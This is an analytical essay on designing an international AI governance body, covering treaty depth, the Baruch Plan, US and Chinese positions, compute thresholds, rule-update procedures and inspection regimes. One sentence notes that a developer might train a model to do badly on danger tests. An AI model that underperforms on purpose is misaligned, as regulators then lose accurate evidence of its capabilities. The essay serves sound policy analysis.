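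Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states may comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes at orchestra concerts there or in a district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Compliance rates likewise don't measure a treaty's "depth", the paper's term for how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

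Several famous agreements look shallow by this measure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers when the Americans were building none. Their next agreement, in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. But when trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments strengthened enforcement too. Under the old rules, either party to a dispute could block the verdict, whereas at the World Trade Organization a verdict took effect unless every member agreed to reject it.

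Downs and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. Each does best if it cheats while the other keeps its word. Call the one-off gain from cheating g. The other side responds by suspending the deal for T periods, and each of those periods costs the cheat b. The deal holds as long as

g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where δ is how much a benefit in the next period is worth today; they set it at 0.95. As the tariff cuts get deeper, g grows faster than b, so the threatened suspension has to last longer. In their example, with tariffs of 100% at the start, a 5% cut needs a threat of two periods. Even the threat of ending the deal forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

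An agreement on frontier training could be harder to sustain than a tariff deal. If a government believed that one secret run would give it a lasting lead, the gain from cheating would be enormous, and a later suspension would not take the lead away.

Downs and his colleagues are more convincing where a rule requires real sacrifice. They acknowledged an exception in the START agreement, which cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% without provisions for enforcement, and they attributed this partly to the collapse of the Soviet system. The Montreal Protocol also came to require far more of its members than it seemed to in 1996. Money for poorer countries and trade restrictions on outsiders both helped, so each side can cite it as evidence. Chayes and Chayes are right that many breaches come from poor drafting or slow administration, as with the late American declarations under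 the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also rightly warned against mistaking compliance for success. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Depth against participation

If deep rules need more enforcement, fewer states will accept them. A designer may therefore have to choose between a mild rule with many members and a strict rule with few. A simple calculation shows what is at stake:

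fall in risky runs worldwide = cut among members × members' share of frontier compute

The following numbers are invented and assume that risky runs are spread across countries in proportion to frontier compute. A mild rule that cuts risky runs by 20% among states holding 90% of frontier compute reduces the world total by 18%. A strict rule that cuts them by 80% among states holding only 10% reduces the total by 8%. To match the mild rule's reduction, the strict rule would have to cover states holding 22.5% of frontier compute.

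These figures assume that no runs move. If half the runs that the strict rule stops go ahead in countries outside the treaty, the world total falls by only 4%, and the strict rule needs 45% coverage to match the mild one. If all of them move, the strict rule achieves nothing, and it could do harm if the new hosts supervise developers less well than the old ones did. The mild rule is less exposed to relocation, because companies have less reason to leave and only a tenth of the world's frontier compute lies outside it. Data centres take years to build, which slows relocation, but a company that already owns or rents capacity in several countries could run its next job elsewhere.

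The invented shares are fairly close to real estimates. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the United States at about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China at about 15%. On those figures, the mild rule would need both countries to join. The rest of the world alone could give the strict rule 10% coverage. If China also joined, coverage would reach 25% and the strict rule would achieve 20%, slightly more than the mild one, as long as few runs moved to the United States.

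### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body meant to combine deep commitments with wide participation. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had asked a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal how to control nuclear energy. The panel did not think inspectors could reliably catch a state that ran its own plants and wanted to cheat, so it recommended that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material.

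President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order a few days later. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

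The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. American forces tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Soviet leaders also expected to be outvoted in any international authority, since most UN members then sided with Washington.

Acheson thought Baruch's clause on the veto was a mistake. He believed that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule, so the clause added little security and gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb, and historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan, however it was drafted.

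An AI agreement would raise the same problem of which side makes concessions first. If Chinese data centres had to open to inspectors while American companies kept their lead, China would see the plan much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's. It would be just as hard to persuade the United States to accept the reverse order.

### What the United States and China say

Both countries set out their positions on 23 September 2026, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios maintained the position he had taken at the summit in India, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

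The United States had already applied this principle to a body with no power over anyone. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A United Nations press release records that the American delegate made her "strong objection" with "sovereignty in mind". The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that she also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This objection is about who would control the body, so softer rules alone would not resolve it.

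The American position has changed within a few years. In March 2024 the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, with 123 co-sponsors including China. Neither this resolution nor a later Chinese-led one was binding, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that both passed by consensus.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. In October China followed with its "Xiong'an Vision", which *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes as a call for rules centred on the UN and for more open-source cooperation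 with developing countries.

China is clearly more open to a UN role than the United States is. But wider access to models and a larger voice for poorer countries would not require China to declare a training run or admit an inspector. It is unclear from these statements whether China would accept an inspectorate, and it does not have to say as long as the United States refuses.

The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. After a summit between Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As announced, the arrangement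 does not limit training. Downs and his colleagues would class it as shallow, since each side gives up almost nothing. It could still be valuable, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was. For example, an AI agent from one country might break into the other's systems, leaving officials only hours to establish whether it was an attack.

### The UN vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media, including CNews, reported 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

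The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI, and supported the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. It would not bind anyone. China, India and Brazil voted for it, as 72news.ru reported, along with Mexico. The reasons that other delegations gave, as EconoTimes summarised them, had little to do with the safety of frontier models:

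- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next global dialogue.

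The 79 votes for the draft and 57 against are a poor guide to which states support an international inspectorate. Norway voted against the draft two months after launching the Call for an international institution, and Canada and Australia, which signed the Call, also objected. Russia sponsored the draft but sees no reason for further limits on military AI. The vote does show that the consensus of 2024 has gone, even for a text without obligations. A proposal for binding rules put to the General Assembly now would probably run into the same dispute over the UN's role.

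### Starting without the leading states

With the United States opposed and China uncommitted, supporters of an international body can wait or start with a smaller club. Mills argues that an IAEA-style institution without the leading developers' home states would have limited practical effect. This is right for direct limits on training. Pilz and colleagues' estimates imply that if a club without the United States or China banned every risky training run on its territory, it would reduce the world total by no more than 10%.

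The best counterexample is the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the United States largely stopped using mines too. But those members had mines to destroy, whereas most states that might join an AI club have no frontier training to give up. The landmine treaty has also proved fragile under pressure. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

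*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), a later paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, makes a stronger argument for a club. If every state negotiates at the start, the least willing ones weaken the rules to a level they can accept. If a few committed states agree on demanding rules first and admit others only when they are ready to meet them, cooperation can end up deeper, as it did in the European Union. While waiting for others to join, an AI club could train inspectors, compare methods for testing models and try out declarations on the data centres it does have. It could also pressure outsiders by setting conditions for access to its market. None of this needs American or Chinese consent, and a working system would already exist if a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing.

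Powerful states that join late rarely accept rules that others have written. The United States refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it disliked the rules on deep-sea mining. In 1994 the other states rewrote those rules largely to meet American objections, but the US Senate has still not approved the convention.

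## How precise the mandate should be and who may update it

If a group of states founds an AI body and waits for the United States or China to join, the body's mandate will have to stay useful for years. Exact wording makes breaches easier to prove but goes out of date sooner.

If the mandate covers "every training run above 10^26 FLOP", a developer that uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP without declaring the run has clearly broken the rule, and the body can prove it with chip records. But its staff have no grounds for questioning a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if they suspect that the model can help people make pathogens. If the mandate instead covers "training runs that pose serious risks", the staff can ask about both models, but either developer can reply that its model is harmless, and somebody then has to decide what "serious" means.

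At the IAEA, member states and the Secretariat have each filled gaps of this kind. Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover "all" peaceful nuclear material, but for about two decades inspectors in practice checked only what states had declared, which suited most governments. After the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had been working on a bomb in secret, partly at a site that inspectors had been visiting. The Secretariat then argued that the existing wording also obliged the agency to look for undeclared material, and the Board agreed. If the founders had written "all declared material", the agency would have needed every state's consent to new wording. (Wider access for inspectors did require a further agreement, which states could decline.)

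The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon. It also has three lists of particular chemicals, with rules on which amounts states must declare and open to inspection. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start, but routine inspection begins only once members have listed it. An AI treaty could similarly pair a general duty to prevent dangerous training with a technical annex, and only the annex would need frequent revision.

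### The IAEA's significant quantity

The nearest nuclear equivalent of a compute threshold is the "significant quantity". Under safeguards agreements, inspectors aim to detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but the agreements do not define the phrase in kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency separately set the amounts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%.

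The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. People often describe these figures as the minimum for a bomb, which Moore (2025) calls a mistake in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

The figures appear in a glossary that "has no legal status" (IAEA, 2001). A state that diverts 3 kilograms of plutonium, less than the significant quantity, has still broken its agreement. Inspectors use the significant quantity to time their visits, so that nobody can divert that much between two visits unnoticed. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for that. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's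 Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to divide the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. The agency has kept its figures. It can revise them without a new treaty, but in practice the budget its members provide limits how far it can lower them.

A threshold also has to be larger than the error in the inspectors' accounts. A site with 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year of realistic use. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected in the missing 5%. The inspectors could still enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at this site, but not one of 10^25.

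### What an AI mandate could count

Thresholds are usually set in training compute, since inspectors can check a developer's figure against the number of chips it used and how long they ran. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The ceilings in four published treaty drafts range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

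Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can produce a capable model with less training compute than such a ceiling allows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

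Compute used after the main training run is harder to capture. California's law counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute customers use to run the finished model.

A mandate could count chips instead, using production and sales records. The American export controls of 2022 and 2023 rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each figure it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the main limit is 4,800. At first the controls applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China with slower connections. The United States closed that loophole a year later. The definition was also too wide. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the definition covered some ordinary processors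 because their designers had started adding units for AI.

Data centres are easier to find than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The EU already requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed. But a rule that covers only large sites would miss a training run spread over many small ones. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that better methods for this "distributed training" could force inspectors to monitor much smaller clusters.

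Measured capabilities come closest to what people actually fear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using this formula:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. A treaty could in principle apply to every model above a certain C, but the scale predicted too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one coding test and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a modest C might still be unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

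Regulators would therefore need separate tests for separate dangers, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Testing also comes too late to stop a training run. The AI Act uses both compute and test results. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP fall under its stricter rules by default, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold based on other evidence, including test results. An international body could also use both, with compute determining who has to report and capability tests determining what happens to the model.

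### How fast a fixed threshold decays

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

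The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They began with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta had used the same methods at different sizes, which let them estimate how much capability extra compute buys:

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on compute, which averaged 0.168, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could thus cut the compute needed to reach the same C by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak point of this estimate is k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains by factors of five and four, but the third implies a factor of twenty, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of nine, with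 a range from 3 to 40.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that sources still differ by a factor of about ten. They differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, but he holds the training data and the model's size fixed, and Epoch AI suspects that most progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Californian institute that favours a halt to frontier development, looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

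The table applies these rates to a run of 10^26 FLOP, which today would occupy about 41,000 H100s for ten weeks.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,500 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 190 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10^23 FLOP | about 40 |
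| 60× (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | less than one |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains at about 10^16 FLOP could be only twentyfold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A small run may therefore benefit less than the table implies. But an inspector has to worry about anyone who can match an old model by any method, including distillation, and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. Even at a threefold gain, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 15 months, and inspectors could no longer rely on satellites to find the site.

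The rate of AI progress may change. Tadepalli models what happens if AI systems take over more and more AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and the largest source of uncertainty about this outcome is how fast efficiency improves. If progress accelerates, a timetable based on past rates could quickly become outdated.

Founders also have to decide what the threshold is for, because that determines which way it should move. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only the few largest runs. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released four years earlier, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many developers far from the frontier. Barnett argues that the threshold must fall, because he wants to keep a fixed level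 of danger under control. A mandate to oversee "frontier AI" leaves the aim open, and the body would have to debate it again at every revision.

### The proposal to stop making training chips

One response to this decay is to control the hardware instead. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, states would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run existing ones. The new chips would restrict operations that are used in training but not in running a model. In an article in Mint, three of the researchers describe a stricter version,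 in which the manufacturer builds an approved model's parameters into the chip.

Such a mandate would be unusually easy to check. Inspectors would examine chip designs at a few factories, all of which depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for their most advanced machines. They would not have to find out how each customer used its chips. But "training-capable" would need an exact definition, and Nvidia's slower chips for China show how quickly a manufacturer can design chips that fall outside one.

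The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Fithian thinks states could register nearly all of them, because expensive equipment leaves records in sales contracts and tax returns. Until new chips replaced them, inspectors would also have to verify that nobody was using the old ones for training. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to do in secret today. But if training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match that run after ten years with two of the same chips. These gains would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and Mint acknowledges that their pace affects how long a pause could last. The full plan also assumes that both the United States and China want it.

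### Four ways to change a technical rule

Whatever the founders decide to count, they will need a way to revise the numbers without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. Existing organisations have several ways to do this.

Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the members meet. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those voting can pass it, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Six months after the official notice, the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. A government that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty. In 1990 members used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals,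 into a complete phase-out. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, treats a government's silence on a treaty change as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Its main safety treaty used to require two thirds of the members to accept each change, and none of the changes they adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 version, two thirds of the members voting in the IMO's safety committee adopt a change, and governments then have at least a year to object. The change fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors.

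The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a board of a few dozen member states, adopts standards by a two-thirds majority. A standard takes effect after three months or more, unless a majority of all ICAO members disapprove. A state that does not intend to comply has 60 days from adoption to declare a "difference", which ICAO reports to the other members. Other members can refuse to recognise the state's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences if these fall below the standard. The process, including consultation before the vote, usually takes about two years.

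The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for technical changes to its lists of chemicals. The Director-General of its inspectorate has 60 days to assess a proposal, and a board of 41 states then has 90 days to make a recommendation by a two-thirds majority. If the board supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change binds all members 180 days after the official notice. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. No state can opt out of an approved change. Members took 20 months to agree to list Novichok nerve agents after attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020.

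After members voted to lower a compute threshold, it would continue to become more outdated until the change took effect. The table shows the shortest delay under each procedure and how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall in that time.

| Procedure | Shortest delay after the vote | Fall at 3× a year | Fall at 6× a year | Options for a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
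| Aviation standard | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | Declare a difference |
| Montreal adjustment | 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | Comply or leave |
| Chemical weapons list | 9 months | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | Send it to the conference |
| IMO tacit acceptance | 18 months | 5.2 times | 15 times | Object and stay out |

With the IMO's timetable and a sixfold gain, a threshold set correctly on the day of the vote would be 15 times too high when it took effect. Members would have to vote for the threshold they expected to need by then, which invites argument about forecasts. The other three procedures are fast enough for yearly revisions if the members agree beforehand.

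If an AI treaty copied the IMO's blocking rule but measured size by frontier compute instead of merchant tonnage, the United States, with roughly 75% of the total, could block any change alone. If every state counted equally, a majority with no frontier developers could impose a limit on the states that have them, and the United States would have a strong reason not to join. The Montreal rule, which requires separate majorities in two groups of states, is a better starting point. States that host frontier training could form one group and the rest the other, although with so few hosts the United States and China might still be able to block a change together.

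### Rules that no parliament approved

The main objection to fast updating is that it binds states to rules they never ratified. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which might look like a technical correction, would probably bring in many more developers, including some in countries that had none above the threshold when they joined. A treaty that a parliament had accepted because it was aimed at a few American and Chinese companies could then also apply to that country's national laboratory.

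An American federal appeals court took this objection seriously in 2006, when it refused to enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court said that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress had not approved them. But in the Clean Air Act, Congress had agreed in advance to adjustments to the Protocol, so the objection is weaker where lawmakers have knowingly agreed to the procedure and its limits.

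The AI Act contains such a procedure. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three. An AI treaty could limit updates more tightly. For example, parliaments could approve the numbers in advance by ratifying a timetable under which the threshold falls threefold every year, from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 and then 1.1 × 10^25. Members could speed up or stop the timetable by a two-thirds vote. They could use a formal amendment, with ratification, for changes to what the treaty covers, such as counting the compute used to run finished models.

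Some governments will not accept even that. In July 2025 the United States used its right to reject new amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main treaty rules on the spread of disease, citing its sovereignty. In October 2025 it threatened visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and the IMO's members postponed the vote for a year. A right to opt out might persuade such a government to join an AI treaty. But if the United States opted out of a lower threshold, the new limit would cover only about a quarter of frontier compute.

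## Who may order an inspection and who may refuse it

A compute threshold is useful only if somebody can check the sites where a developer might exceed it. Routine inspections seldom cause a dispute because they follow a schedule that the state has already accepted. Non-routine inspections are harder because they happen when inspectors doubt what the state has told them. The IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty have different rules for starting one. The rules differ most in what happens if the governing board does nothing.

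### The IAEA's special inspection

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, routine inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have listed for each plant. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover other places and records. The IAEA's model agreement sets out the procedure:

1. The secretariat and the state consult at once.
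2. Inspectors get the extra access "in agreement with the State".
3. If the two sides disagree, either can take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, whose decision binds both.
4. If the matter cannot wait, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay, even during arbitration.

The Board needs a simple majority of those voting, so 18 votes are enough if all 35 members vote. The agreement allows each side 30 days to name an arbitrator, but it sets no deadline for letting inspectors in. If the state still refuses, the Board cannot force entry. It can report the matter to the UN Security Council, suspend the agency's assistance to the state and ask for materials and equipment back.

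### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only the strategic points and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. According to the Acronym Institute, Iraq might have produced a nuclear weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the work. The agency already had the right to ask for special inspections, but had never carried one out at an undeclared site in any country.

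After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare its whole nuclear programme and told the IAEA to inspect it and remove or destroy anything related to weapons. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspection department, points out in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that this mandate went beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement and did not come from the IAEA's Board. Iraq still resisted, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq accepted these inspections after losing a war and while under sanctions, so they are a poor model for a body that the United States and China would have to join voluntarily.

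The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant for ordinary members. A state that adopts one tells the agency about more of its activities, including research that involves no nuclear material, and opens every stage of its nuclear industry to inspectors, from mines to waste stores. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Because the state agrees to all this in advance, a visit is not an accusation. The agency makes more than a hundred such visits in a typical year.

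The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 states have one in force. According to UNIDIR's study, eight states fell short of their safeguards obligations, and none had a Protocol in force at the time. That is probably partly because a government with something to hide has good reason not to sign. The Protocol also doesn't make hidden plants easy to find. Heinonen writes that finding them usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the IAEA lacks.

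### North Korea's refusal

Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, counted only two attempts at a special inspection up to then. One was easy because Romania's new government wanted it. In April 1992 the government asked the IAEA to look into small nuclear experiments under the fallen communist regime, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

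The other was in North Korea, which made its first declaration in 1992. Inspectors' samples did not match its account of how it had separated plutonium, and the agency wanted to see two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected held waste. It first proposed an informal visit, which IAEA officials thought would be "less dramatic than a special inspection". When that failed, they signalled on 9 January 1993 that they needed the information under the rules for special inspections. A mission to Pyongyang later that month did not settle the matter, and in February the Director General formally requested a special inspection.

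After looking at American satellite photographs, the Board decided on 25 February that access to the two sites was essential and urgent. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, 82 days after the agency's January message, the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which on 11 May called on it to comply, as an IAEA fact sheet records. The inspectors never got into the two sites.

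The rule did make North Korea's refusal public, and the Board acted within weeks. But it could not get inspectors in, and the case may have made officials more cautious about asking for special inspections. Heinonen also attributes this caution to the Board's statement after Iraq that such inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", which some people took to mean never. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian building that looked like an unfinished reactor, and inspectors later found uranium particles there. Syria restricted their access to related places and people. Heinonen thought a special inspection was warranted, but the agency's chief did not ask for one.

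### The challenge inspection for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The secretariat cannot start such an inspection itself. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, must notify the state to be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at its border.

The Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, three quarters of all Council members must vote to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 seats, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. When the Council adopted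 a decision against Syria for using chemical weapons, 29 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 9 abstained, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That majority would have been two votes short of stopping a challenge inspection.

Once the team arrives at the border, the host has a series of deadlines, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out:

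- Within 12 hours, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 24 hours, it accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn or proposes another that includes all of it.
- Within 36 hours, it brings the team to the site.
- Within 108 hours, it lets the team inside, even if they are still arguing about the boundary.

The inspection can then last 84 hours, so the whole visit can take 192 hours, or eight days, according to the timetable in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006). Under "managed access", the host can limit what inspectors see by covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose only some of the buildings to enter. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way.

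No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the team finds nothing. The accused can retaliate with a request of its own. Four and a half days is also long enough to clean up a small laboratory.

Governments have mostly chosen responses other than challenge inspections. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection could have tested their suspicions before bombs destroyed the evidence, although the inspectors would have depended on the Syrian government for safe passage. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some cheating,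 but nobody can measure this effect.

### The on-site inspection in the test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the vote. Again only a state can ask, and it must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical evidence of its own. The treaty text from the CTBTO (2023), the organisation that runs those stations, contains this timetable:

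1. The Director-General tells the accused state within six hours, and the state has 72 hours to explain itself.
2. The Executive Council votes within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.
3. If they approve, the team arrives at the border within six days of the request.
4. Within 25 days of the approval, the team sends a progress report. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26, vote to end it.

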